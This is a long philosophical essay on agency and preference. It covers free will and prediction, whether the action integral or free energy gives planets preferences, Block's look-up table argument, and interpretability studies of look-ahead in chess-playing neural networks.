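No amount of knowledge or computing power allows a predictor to give the device a correct prediction. Let *f* be the rule the device follows, so that *f*(green) = red and *f*(red) = green. A correct prediction would have to be a colour *x* such that *f*(*x*) = *x*, and there isn't one. The prediction is one of the causes of what the device does, so the predictor must know which prediction it will give before it can work out what the device will do. A second person who watches and writes down her own prediction without showing it to the device can be right every time.

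So Maria may be able to defy any prediction we reveal to her, even if determinism is true, but this doesn't answer the consequence argument. Given the exact state of the world, including the prediction, the device will flash one particular colour. It would have flashed the other if its input had been different, which nobody disputes. If that gives the device an alternative in the sense that "ought" requires, then a lamp with two bulbs and a switch has one too.

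Ismael draws a more ambitious conclusion from relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect what Maria does on Sunday only if light from it could have reached her by then. More events meet this condition on Sunday than on Saturday, because signals have had another day to arrive, and light travels about 26 billion kilometres in a day. Whatever had happened within reach of Maria by Saturday, something from farther away could still arrive and change what she did. Ismael therefore denies that anything in her causal past on Saturday had already fixed her decision on Sunday.

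This is a good reason not to think that the conditions around Maria settle her decision long before she makes it. But van Inwagen's *P*₀ covers the whole world, including regions from which no signal had yet reached her. Maria can't affect what happened there either, so his premise that she has no choice about *P*₀ still seems true. And by the time she decides, everything that determines her decision has reached her. Ismael says she draws no conclusions about free will, though she thinks the ability to defy revealed predictions has a good claim to be the sense in which we are free.

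Ismael also describes the opposite kind of device, which answers the question "What answer are you about to give?" Any answer it gives is correct. She thinks deciding is similar. When Maria asks herself what she will decide, no evidence about the past can make her answer false, because giving the answer is making the decision. This explains why Maria can deliberate without first refuting determinism, but it doesn't establish that a different decision was open to her.

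### What would settle the dispute

Physics probably won't settle this. Compatibilists could accept a proof that the world is deterministic and keep their view. If physicists proved that it isn't, the consequence argument would no longer apply to us, but we would still have to explain how chance gives anyone control. Suppose the program that chooses the delivery van's routes breaks ties with numbers computed in advance. Replacing them with a truly random source would make the program indeterministic, but it would be strange if there were now something it should do when there wasn't before.

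Counting opinions won't help much either, because people could be wrong about what "ought" requires. List reports a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. He also cites a 2025 study by Carstensen and colleagues. According to its title, dualists and physicalists agree that free will is incompatible with determinism.

The disagreement is mostly about which facts count when we ask what someone can do. We agree about many cases. A locked door excuses Maria from visiting her uncle, while laziness doesn't. Courts treat a planned crime differently from harm done while sleepwalking. A severe fear of spiders is a harder case. Some philosophers think it makes a person unable even to try to touch one, while Schwarz suspects it only makes her want very strongly not to. All these conditions are equally part of the physical state of the world, so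 an incompatibilist who thinks the complete state is what matters can't use it to explain why we excuse some people and not others.

Compatibilists therefore need an account of ability that makes these distinctions without mentioning determinism and gives the right answer in cases they didn't design it for. If they had one, it would be hard to see why the complete state of the world should also count. Incompatibilists would need to show that every such account fails in some case, for example by describing someone who meets all its conditions only because a manipulator arranged her brain that morning, but who plainly couldn't have done otherwise. They would then have to show that she is excused because earlier events determined her choice, not because another person interfered with it.

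## Whether the laws of motion give a planet a preference

Barta's argument works only if physical law gives a planet both alternatives and a ranking of them. The ranking is harder to find, because Newton's laws describe how Mars accelerates without comparing this to anything else it might do. But physicists can also state the same laws as a comparison between whole paths, using a single number for each path to identify the one Mars takes. If a planet has a preference of its own, this comparison seems the most likely place to find it.

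### The action integral

Suppose a body goes from one place to another in a fixed time. Imagine all the paths it could have taken between those places in that time, including paths that break the laws of motion. For each path, take the body's kinetic energy *K* minus its potential energy *V* at every moment, and add up the results over time. This gives the action integral:

*S* = ∫ (*K* − *V*) d*t*.

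The real path makes *S* stationary, which means that a small change to the path makes almost no difference to *S*. For example, suppose a 1 kg puck slides 2 metres across smooth ice in 2 seconds. Its potential energy doesn't change, so we can set *V* to zero. At a steady metre per second, *K* is half a joule and *S* is 1. If the puck instead covers 1 − *d* metres in the first second and 1 + *d* in the next, then

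*S* = ½(1 − *d*)² + ½(1 + *d*)² = 1 + *d*².

With *d* = 0.1, *S* is 1.01, and with *d* = 0.01 it is 1.0001, so a change in the path that is ten times smaller has a hundred times less effect on *S*. The steady path is the stationary one, and a real puck follows it.

People have read purpose into this rule because it refers to where the body ends up and seems to select a path by comparing it with others. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) describes the final state as if it determined the path that leads there, but denies that we can say an object really chooses or calculates. Richard Feynman raised the same puzzle about light, which takes the quickest route between two points. He compared it to a lifeguard who runs along the beach before she starts swimming, because she is faster on land. Unlike light, though, the lifeguard can see the swimmer she is trying to reach. Glick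 (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, quotes Feynman's question about the light: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

Pierre Maupertuis, who announced a version of the principle in 1744, took the purpose literally. According to *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023), he thought that nature uses as little action as possible, under a rule laid down by the Creator. In Salamon's terms, the paths would be the planet's alternatives, and the action integral would give their payoffs, with lower values being better.

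### When the real path isn't the cheapest

The usual name, "the principle of least action", is misleading. Consider a mass *m* on a spring, at rest where the spring is neither stretched nor squeezed. Staying there is the real path, and *S* = 0 because *K* and *V* are both zero. Compare this with a path on which the mass goes out one metre and back in a time *T*, following half a sine wave:

*x*(*t*) = sin(π*t*/*T*).

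On this path *K* = ½*m*(π/*T*)² cos²(π*t*/*T*) and *V* = ½*m*ω² sin²(π*t*/*T*), where ω is 2π divided by the spring's natural period. The squares of the sine and the cosine both average ½, so

*S* = (*mT*/4)(π²/*T*² − ω²).

If *T* is short, the mass has to move fast, so the kinetic term is larger than the potential term and *S* is positive. But if *T* is more than half the natural period, *S* is negative. The mass stays still even though going out and back would then give a lower action integral.

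The table gives *S* for a 1 kg mass with a natural period of 2 seconds. The last column is for a path with three half waves instead of one.

| Duration | At rest | One half wave | Three half waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 3.7 | 43.2 |
| 1 second | 0 | 0 | 19.7 |
| 2 seconds | 0 | −3.7 | 6.2 |

Moriconi (2021) proves in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* that the oscillator's real path is guaranteed to have the least action integral only if it lasts less than half a period. Over longer times, the real path is like the top of a mountain pass, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another. Gray and Taylor (2007) show in *When action is not least* that the real path is never a true maximum, because adding rapid wiggles to it can always increase the action integral. Glick's suggestion that stationary paths include maxima is therefore wrong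 for ordinary mechanical systems, but paths that are neither minima nor maxima are enough to support his conclusion that nature isn't economising.

The same is true of planets. Gray and Taylor find that an orbit has the least action integral among nearby paths in its plane only up to one full revolution. If the comparison paths can also leave the plane, the limit comes sooner. For a nearly circular orbit, small displacements out of the plane obey the same equation as the mass on the spring, so the limit is half a revolution, or about 343 days for Mars. Anyone who says that Mars prefers the smallest action integral must therefore say that it satisfies this preference over ten months but not over twelve, although it moves the same way throughout.

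Saying that Mars prefers a stationary action integral, rather than a small one, would fit its motion but wouldn't give us much of a ranking. Gray and Taylor point out that two different elliptical orbits can typically take a body between the same two positions in the same time. Both have stationary action, and the body's starting velocity determines which one it follows, even if the other has a lower action integral. A participant in the 2009 thread similarly argued that a physical system shows no preference between one local optimum and another. Someone replied that could/should algorithms get stuck in local optima too, which is true, but a stuck algorithm has at least taken the best option it found.

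### More, less or something else

We could also multiply the action integral by −1. Every path that makes *S* stationary also makes −*S* stationary, so "Mars prefers less action" and "Mars prefers more action" lead to the same orbit. The delivery van's route was likewise consistent with wanting either a fast journey or a slow one.

The mathematician Leonhard Euler, who supported Maupertuis, noticed that the sign made no difference. Veldman argues that this was a serious problem for the idea of a budget, since spending money should differ from receiving it. A budget also needs a meaningful zero, and Euler saw that there might be no principled way to choose one.

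Maupertuis's integral differed from the modern one. He multiplied mass by speed and added this up over the distance travelled. Since distance is speed multiplied by time, this equals mass times speed squared, added up over time. Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared is conserved, so d'Arcy, one of Maupertuis's critics, asked whether nature minimized this quantity or conserved it.

Physicists still use both integrals, the modern one to compare paths that take the same time and Maupertuis's to compare paths with the same energy. The two versions therefore give a planet different alternatives and different scores, but both predict the same motion. A path can also minimize one integral without minimizing the other. If we ignore air resistance and treat gravity as uniform, a thrown ball's path always has the least modern action, but Gray and Taylor show that it may not minimize Maupertuis's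 integral. If these rankings were the ball's preferences, we would need to know which was the real one, and we couldn't learn that from the ball's motion.

Veldman thinks problems like these led scientists to reject Maupertuis's purposes. A curved mirror can reflect light along a path that makes his integral larger than it is on neighbouring paths. A defender could still reply that nature prefers a minimum and settles for something else when the mirror's shape doesn't allow one. This defence was hard to sustain because Maupertuis wanted a single principle for everything, but he had to state it differently for light, for collisions and for bodies at rest, and each version minimised a different quantity.

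### Who chooses the destination

We had to say where the body would end up before we could compare paths. The person doing the calculation supplies this endpoint, and we can eliminate it by working out what the principle implies at each moment.

For the spring, let *x* be the real path and *x* + η a nearby one, where η is zero at both ends. If *k* is the stiffness of the spring, and dots stand for rates of change, the first-order change in the action integral is

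∫ (*m*ẋη̇ − *kx*η) d*t* = −∫ (*m*ẍ + *kx*)η d*t*.

This is zero for every possible η only if *m*ẍ = −*kx* at every moment, which is Newton's law for a spring and includes no endpoint. Something similar holds for planets. *A Sharper Image* (2020) recalls that Feynman gave three almost equivalent formulations of the law of gravitation, in terms of forces, a local field and least action. Only the last seems to involve comparing paths.

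*Between Laws and Models*, a study of the philosophy of mechanics, argues that an explanation by present causes is at least as good as one by final causes. This doesn't show that final causes are unreal. But we normally know where Mars is and how fast it is moving, and want to find out where it will be. To use the fixed-endpoint version of the principle of least action, we would already need that answer. Gondran and Gondran (2012), in *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature*, accordingly treat that version as an observer's way of working out a path in retrospect. They think nature uses a different version, which starts from initial conditions and needs no final cause.

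The delivery van's program also has a destination, but this one is stored in memory, so the van goes somewhere else if we change the address. Changing the endpoint in a calculation about Mars does not affect Mars' motion. It gives us the path of a planet that started with a different velocity.

When people ask what a planet wants, they usually mean where it would prefer to be. The action integral doesn't determine this for Mars either. We can add to it any quantity that depends only on when and where a path ends, and the equations of motion will stay the same. Depending on the quantity we choose, ending up in the Sun can score better or worse than staying in orbit.

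### Gibbs free energy

Barta's physical reason for denying that a planet wants to be a whale was that becoming one wouldn't minimise its Gibbs free energy. He didn't rely on the action integral. Gibbs free energy is a system's enthalpy (roughly, its heat content) minus its absolute temperature times its entropy. At constant temperature and pressure, a system left to itself changes in ways that lower its Gibbs free energy until it reaches equilibrium.

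For example, melting 18 grams of ice raises its enthalpy by about 6,010 joules and its entropy by about 22 joules per degree. At 10°C, which is 283 degrees above absolute zero, melting changes its free energy by 6,010 − 283 × 22 = −216 joules, so the ice melts. At −10°C, melting would change its free energy by 6,010 − 263 × 22 = +224 joules, so the ice stays frozen.

This looks more like a preference than the action integral does, because it has a direction and ranks outcomes. But the ranking depends on the temperature of the room. The free energy of the ice falls because the total entropy of the ice and its surroundings rises, so it is unclear why we should attribute the preference to the ice alone.

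Barta's opponent correctly replied that Gibbs free energy doesn't seem to apply to the motion of planets. Mars isn't settling into equilibrium with its surroundings as it orbits the Sun. The sum of its kinetic and potential energy stays almost constant, and if it kept losing energy, it would spiral inwards. Water runs downhill and stays there because friction turns its kinetic energy into heat. Something like this does happen to Phobos, a moon of Mars, which tides draw about 2 centimetres closer to the planet every year. But Mars isn't falling into the Sun in this way, so its orbit is poor evidence that orbiting bodies want to fall.

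Barta later said he had meant the remark only as a quick reality check. He still thought free energy would limit a planet's first steps towards becoming a whale. That may be true, but as he had conceded, it isn't evidence that the planet doesn't want to become a whale.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed a more ambitious theory, the free-energy principle. Its free energy is a statistical quantity, which is different from the chemists' one. Suppose a system is in sensory state *s*, meaning the state of whatever parts of it the outside world affects directly. Its free energy is

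*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*.

Here *p*(*s*) is the system's long-run probability of being in state *s*, so the first term is large when the state is unusual. The system's internal state encodes probabilities for what is going on outside the system, and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far these are from the correct ones.

Suppose a bacterium detects low sugar 20% of the time, and when it does, there is a 90% chance that it is swimming away from food. When it detects low sugar, the first term is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If its internal state encodes the probability that it is swimming away from food as 90%, *D* is zero. If it encodes 50%, *D* is 0.51 and *F* rises to 2.12. The bacterium can therefore reduce its free energy *F* by improving its estimate, which Friston treats as perception, or by swimming to where low sugar is rarer, which he treats as action.

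The argument for the principle starts from the premise that a thing needs a boundary to remain distinct from its surroundings. Given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. If the thing lasts, it spends most of its time in states that are typical for it, so we can describe it as tending to return to them. Friston then interprets its internal states as estimates of what is outside, and concludes that the thing behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting to keep them as it expects.

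Stones last too, so the principle also covers them. The inside of a stone warms and cools with the weather, and we could call its temperature an estimate of the temperature outside. But in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston and colleagues distinguish inert things from active ones, and ordinary things from "strange" ones, which we can describe as inferring their own actions. They think that "sentient" may be a suitable description only for strange things. So a defender of the parity claim can't use the principle to show that a stone has goals in the same sense as Maria.

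The principle has another problem as an account of preference, because it treats the states a system usually occupies as the ones it prefers. If Maria has had a bad back for thirty years, that is her usual state, but she would still like to be rid of it. By the principle's standard, Mars would prefer its orbit simply because that is where we find it. This is very close to a trivial interpretation, although the principle also makes claims about boundaries and inference that could be false.

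Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai questioned those claims in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They gave counterexamples to a central lemma in the original version and showed that different papers had defined the boundary in ways that weren't equivalent. They also thought that the lemma, even where it held, didn't sufficiently justify describing the system as making inferences. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these observations concerned an early formulation, and explained which connections between a system's parts the theory allows. Biehl and his co-authors had said that the general idea might still be worth pursuing.

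Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), tested the argument on linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest it might cover. They found that its conditions held for only a narrow range of these systems, and that the ones that qualified had a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in a living thing. They also found that a crucial step assumes that the change in a system's average state equals the average of the changes in its states, which isn't true in general.

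Friston's more recent work describes whole paths instead of a long-run distribution of states. This avoids some of the assumptions that critics attacked, but it doesn't fix the original derivation. Defenders compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, and say that we should judge it by the models it helps us build, since no experiment could refute it. If they are right, the free energy principle can't by itself be evidence that anything has a preference, for much the same reasons that the action integral can't.

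Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead presented a model of this kind in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). Their program tracks the small parts of a simulated system and identifies which belong to the inside or boundary of a larger object. In simple tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse and a simulated cell. This shows that the idea of a boundary can help to find objects in raw data. But the method worked for the toy as well as the cell, so we can't use a boundary to tell which of them, if either, wants anything.

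### Scientists under time pressure

Talk of nature's preferences seems natural even to people who know the physics. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested whether people fall back on purpose as an explanation when they can't think carefully. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false. One of the false explanations was that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Some scientists had about three seconds for each answer, while others had no time limit.

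The scientists accepted more of the unwarranted explanations when they had to hurry. They remained accurate on control items, so the time limit hadn't simply made them careless. Undergraduates and members of the public showed the same effect and accepted more of these explanations overall. In a second study, the scientists did no better than scholars in the humanities. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that long education reduces the tendency, but specialising in science doesn't reduce it further.

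This is evidence about the people who describe nature. It makes "the planet prefers this path" weaker testimony, because physicists may find the phrase natural whether or not it is true. But it can't show that the phrase is false, since people are also quick to see purpose in what other people do, and they are usually right about that. The statements in the study also weren't about the action integral. Most physicists who say that nature prefers one path would probably withdraw the word "prefers" if questioned.

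### Purpose as a constraint

In the best surviving defence of purpose in physics, Glick drops the idea that planets want to get somewhere, but argues that the principle of least action may still explain why they move as they do, by limiting what a whole path can be like. Conservation of energy sets a similar limit. A swing that nobody is pushing can't rise higher than the point where you let it go, and this seems to explain something about its motion without describing the forces on it.

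Glick thinks a principle is more likely to be a real constraint if it would still hold under different laws of motion. The principle of least action does well by this test, since physicists kept it when relativity replaced Newton's laws. Max Planck ranked it highest among physical laws for this reason. In quantum theory, it holds only as an approximation. In Feynman's version of the theory, every path makes a contribution that depends on its action integral, and for large bodies the contributions nearly cancel except around the stationary path. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem thinks this removes any need for purpose. Glick is less sure, because the cancelling paths may be only a method of calculation.

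We could call this kind of explanation teleological. *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education* defends some explanations in physics that cite end states, on the grounds that they rest on necessary constraints, but grants that it is a mistake to imply that objects act intentionally. Glick doesn't rule out a broad sense of "teleology" either. But he points out that the endpoint of a path needn't be good for whatever reaches it, and that a stationary action integral isn't the best one in any obvious sense. So even if he is right that the principle explains the orbit of Mars, it doesn't make that orbit one that Mars should have.

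To establish a stronger kind of purpose, physicists would have to find that the future affects motion in a way that the present doesn't already account for. Suppose two planets had the same position, velocity and surroundings, but moved differently today because they were due to be in different places in 2040. If we pushed one of them and, unlike an ordinary planet, it changed course to arrive on time, we would have a good reason to say that it was trying to get there. We would also have to give up Barta's assumption of determinism.

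## Whether internal workings matter when behaviour is the same

Suppose a company has two warehouse robots. One compares routes before it moves. The other looks up each move in a table that lists, for every possible history of inputs, the move the first robot would make. Nobody could tell the robots apart by watching them or giving them new parcels to deliver. Are they both agents?

If agents are systems that compute alternatives, the robot with the table isn't one, because it never compares anything. If agency depends on which description predicts best, both robots are agents, since "it wants to get the parcel to the gate" predicts their behaviour equally well. If a goal requires error and correction, the answer may depend on where the table came from.

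In the 2009 discussion, Salamon asked why anyone would design a could/should agent instead of a look-up table or a jumble of wires that doesn't work like an agent. Vladimir Nesov replied that he saw no salient distinction. He wrote that an agent is one kind of jumble of wires, and also a highly compressed version of something that gives the same outputs as a look-up table.

"The same behaviour" can mean acting the same way in the actual circumstances, or having the same policy, which means acting the same way in any circumstances. A participant in the thread observed that someone who has just died in 3000 BC has no more effect on the world than a tree, though the two are very different inside. Maria asleep does little more than a log, but she would get up if the fire alarm rang, so her policy differs from the log's. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition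 for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the best player at a poker table, who loses through bad luck but would probably have won with other cards. These cases are fairly easy because we could in principle observe the difference by changing the circumstances. The two robots are harder because their policies are identical.

### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligence isn't only a matter of behaviour. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge types questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would do as well as a person, but Block thought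 it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

The argument seems to apply to the robots too. Somebody or something compared the ramp with the lift when the company filled in the table, but the robot only retrieves the result.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose a robot can receive any of 10 inputs at each of 20 steps. There are 10 possible histories after one step, 100 after two, and so on, so the table needs

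10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries.

Writing the table at a billion entries a second would take about 3,500 years. It would have roughly a million times as many entries as a human brain has synapses, which are commonly estimated at 100 trillion. Each further step makes the table ten times larger. A planner like the delivery van's avoids this growth because its program can stay the same length for a longer journey.

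A table of every answer would be too big to fit in a brain, so something no bigger than a brain that behaves sensibly over such a range of histories must have a more compact way of producing its answers. It needn't do this by comparing alternatives, since a few thousand rules of thumb might do nearly as well. The table's size also doesn't refute Block. He was asking whether intelligence consists in behaviour, and a table too big to build can still be a counterexample to that definition if it is conceivable.

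Although the two robots respond identically to every input, they also differ physically, so they respond differently to changes inside them. An engineer can change many of the planner's choices at once by changing its estimate for the ramp. The other robot has no estimate to change, so the engineer would have to find and rewrite an enormous number of separate entries to get the same effect.

### Does a rock compute alternatives?

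To use this difference, we need to say what a system is computing. One participant in the thread thought a human brain clearly evaluates options and a rock doesn't. Another didn't exactly dispute this but knew of no way to make the judgement precise.

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Over seven minutes, a rock passes through seven different physical states, *p*₁ to *p*₇, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. Putnam defines A as "*p*₁ or *p*₃ or *p*₅ or *p*₇" and B as "*p*₂ or *p*₄ or *p*₆". By these definitions, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton, and each state causes the next. With other definitions, it would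 go through the states of a planner that considers the lift, considers the ramp and picks the ramp.

It is harder for a rock to implement an automaton that has inputs and outputs, but Putnam thought that anything with the same inputs and outputs as the automaton would implement it. If he was right, the robot with the table would be carrying out the planner's computation, and describing what it computes would add nothing to describing how it behaves.

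David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an automaton's rules also cover states it never enters. Under its rules, the planner would return "lift" if the ramp took 100 seconds, even if the ramp never takes that long. Putnam's definitions cover only the seven states that occurred. If the rock had been warmer at the start, it would have been in a state outside those seven, and we have no reason to expect it to follow the automaton's rules from there.

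Chalmers saw that this requirement wasn't strong enough. If an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, we can combine the clock readings and dial positions to satisfy the rules of any automaton without inputs, including the rules for states that don't occur. So he also required the automaton's state to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. In the planner, one piece of memory holds the ramp's time and another holds the lift's. If we change only one, the planner must make the right choice for the new times. The robot with the table fails this requirement, and as far as anyone knows, a rock does too.

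Determinism doesn't undermine this reply. The state of the world may have guaranteed that the ramp's entry would be 60 this morning, but an engineer can still change it to 100 and see what the robot does.

Barta himself denied that a rock is a general-purpose computer. He argued that we have to keep expanding the interpretation to read an arbitrary calculation into a random process. In Putnam's example, a million steps would require definitions that list a million physical states, and we would have to know the automaton's next state before we could add to the list. We would learn nothing from the rock that we hadn't already worked out. By contrast, once we know where the planner stores its estimate for the ramp, we can read the estimate there every day.

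Barta still thought that rocks met Salamon's definition of an agent, because they embody the laws of physics. His argument about growing interpretations doesn't count against this view, because the laws are short and cover every step. But Chalmers's requirement does count against it, because neither a pebble nor Mars seems to have separate parts that correspond to the scores of different paths.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

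Chalmers's requirement concerns computation in general, while *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) offers a test for beliefs and goals in particular. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Biehl and Virgo assume we know how a system's physical states change, and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs that guide the best available action.

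Suppose a parcel is behind either the left or the right door, and a sensor gives the correct side three times out of four. A machine keeps a count, *m*, which starts at 0. It adds 1 each time the sensor indicates left and subtracts 1 each time the sensor indicates right. We can interpret the count as a belief that the parcel is behind the left door with probability 3ᵐ/(1 + 3ᵐ).

| Count | Attributed probability of "left" | Best guess |
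|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | Right |
| 0 | 0.50 | Either |
| 1 | 0.75 | Left |
| 2 | 0.90 | Left |
| 3 | 0.96 | Left |

This interpretation must meet two conditions. First, after each reading, the machine's new state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule gives. For example, if the count is 1 and the sensor indicates left again, the odds should rise from 3:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.90, and the count does rise to 2, which represents those odds. Second, the machine must act as well as possible given that belief. If its goal is to guess the correct door as often as it can, it must guess left whenever the count is positive and right whenever it is negative.

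As in the framework of McGregor and his co-authors, the beliefs needn't be true. The interpretation would still be consistent if the parcel were in a van outside.

The test also requires a system to follow Bayes' rule exactly. If the count can't go above 3, another "left" reading at 3 should raise the probability to 0.99, but the state stays the same, so this interpretation fails. People rarely follow Bayes' rule exactly, so they would presumably fail too. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they leave out approximate reasoning, and they don't claim that their assumptions are realistic for living things.

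The test doesn't distinguish a planner from a look-up table. The state of a machine that uses a table is its place in the table, which records the history so far. We can assign to each history the belief that a perfect reasoner would have after it, and the entries already give the best actions, so the table passes. The test also seems to allow an empty interpretation like the doom environment, in which every action is equally good. It therefore limits which beliefs we can attribute to a system alongside a given goal, but it doesn't answer Block.

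Kagan and colleagues classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react only to the present input, and Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III, a system's own activity changes its rules, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. But as with Kenton and colleagues' test, we can always describe a deterministic system as following one fixed rule if we count its adjustable settings as part of its memory. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II. This suggests that a system's class depends partly on how we describe it.

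### Does capable behaviour require a model of the world?

Even if a look-up table is possible in principle, it might turn out that any capable system we could really build must contain something agent-like. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They consider an agent that accepts goals made of several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. They assume that

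- its surroundings have finitely many states, and it can always see which one they are in;
- what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, with probabilities that don't change;
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

They don't assume anything about how the agent works, only that it is competent. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who knows its policy can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

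√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of attempts, and δ is 0.1. For an agent competent only at two-step goals, the error could be as large as 0.60, so we learn very little. The error is at most 0.06 for 101-step goals and 0.02 for 1,001-step goals.

In the proof, the agent can aim either for the door to open more than *r* times in 100 attempts or for it to open at most *r* times. A perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is low, and switches to "at most *r*" when we raise *r* to around 80. So we can learn how reliable the door is from where the agent switches, without trying the door ourselves.

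Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became competent at longer goals.

Agents that pursue only goals they can achieve at the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always acts perfectly, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. Acting perfectly only requires picking the action most likely to work, not knowing how likely it is to work.

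Another limitation, which they point out, is that the proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Since the theorem concerns only the policy, a look-up table with the same policy would contain the model in the same sense. The result therefore shows what information a capable agent must have, but not how it uses that information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything around them, but an extension of this kind wouldn't solve the look-up table problem.

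Alex Altair and others have worked on a question closer to Block's, which is when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. They call this the agent structure problem. The table shows that the answer can't be "always", so in 2024 Altair proposed considering only policies that do well in a wide range of environments and have a fairly short description. This excludes huge tables, which is sensible because real brains and computers have to fit into a limited space. He hopes to prove that any remaining policy must be close to a system that models the world and chooses actions by their predicted results. This is a plan for a theorem, and much of the difficulty is in defining "close".

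### Looking for look-ahead in a chess network

We can also examine the internal workings of a capable system. Chess networks are useful for this because we know what planning in chess would involve. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a programmed search, but the network can also play alone. It then picks a move in a single pass through its layers, without being programmed to consider later moves. It could be relying on rules of thumb, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

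*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chess network already uses the third move of a sequence when it chooses the first, counting each player's turn as a move. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on the third move.

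The network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares. The researchers altered the position slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it was working on the original position. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the third move would end, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for even the most influential of the squares not involved in the change or in White's two moves lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

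They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A single number controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They then trained a simple program to work out the third move from the network's activity. It correctly predicted where the move would end 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program on a network with random settings.

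This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move in these puzzles, because changing the information changed the choice. But Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely to help. They also followed only one line of play, while an agent in Salamon's sense has to compare several.

### What later studies found

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network and found traces of the fifth and, more faintly, the seventh. He also studied 609 positions in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. When he disrupted the square for the third move of one line, the network often became more likely to start the other. We would expect this if it were weighing the two lines, but Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

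*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a newer Leela network down into simpler components and traces which of them supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributes this error to the network putting too much weight on a defensive consideration. So we can sometimes say which alternative a network misjudged and why.

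Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and worked out which move it would play if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles an intermediate layer had the right move, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found that the look-ahead was still there. Zeroing the same link still made the correct move less likely, and they could still read the third move from the network's activity with up to 79% accuracy.

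Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the solution. When they adjusted the activity of a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment let the network solve 519 it had previously failed but made it fail 129 it had previously solved.

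This network seems to look ahead, but it doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports, so it isn't a tidy could/should algorithm. This needn't disqualify it as an agent, since people don't always act on their conclusions either. Maria may work out that she should leave the party by eleven and still be there at one. But it does mean that we can't predict what a system will do just by finding a planning process inside it.

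### Planning in a box-pushing game

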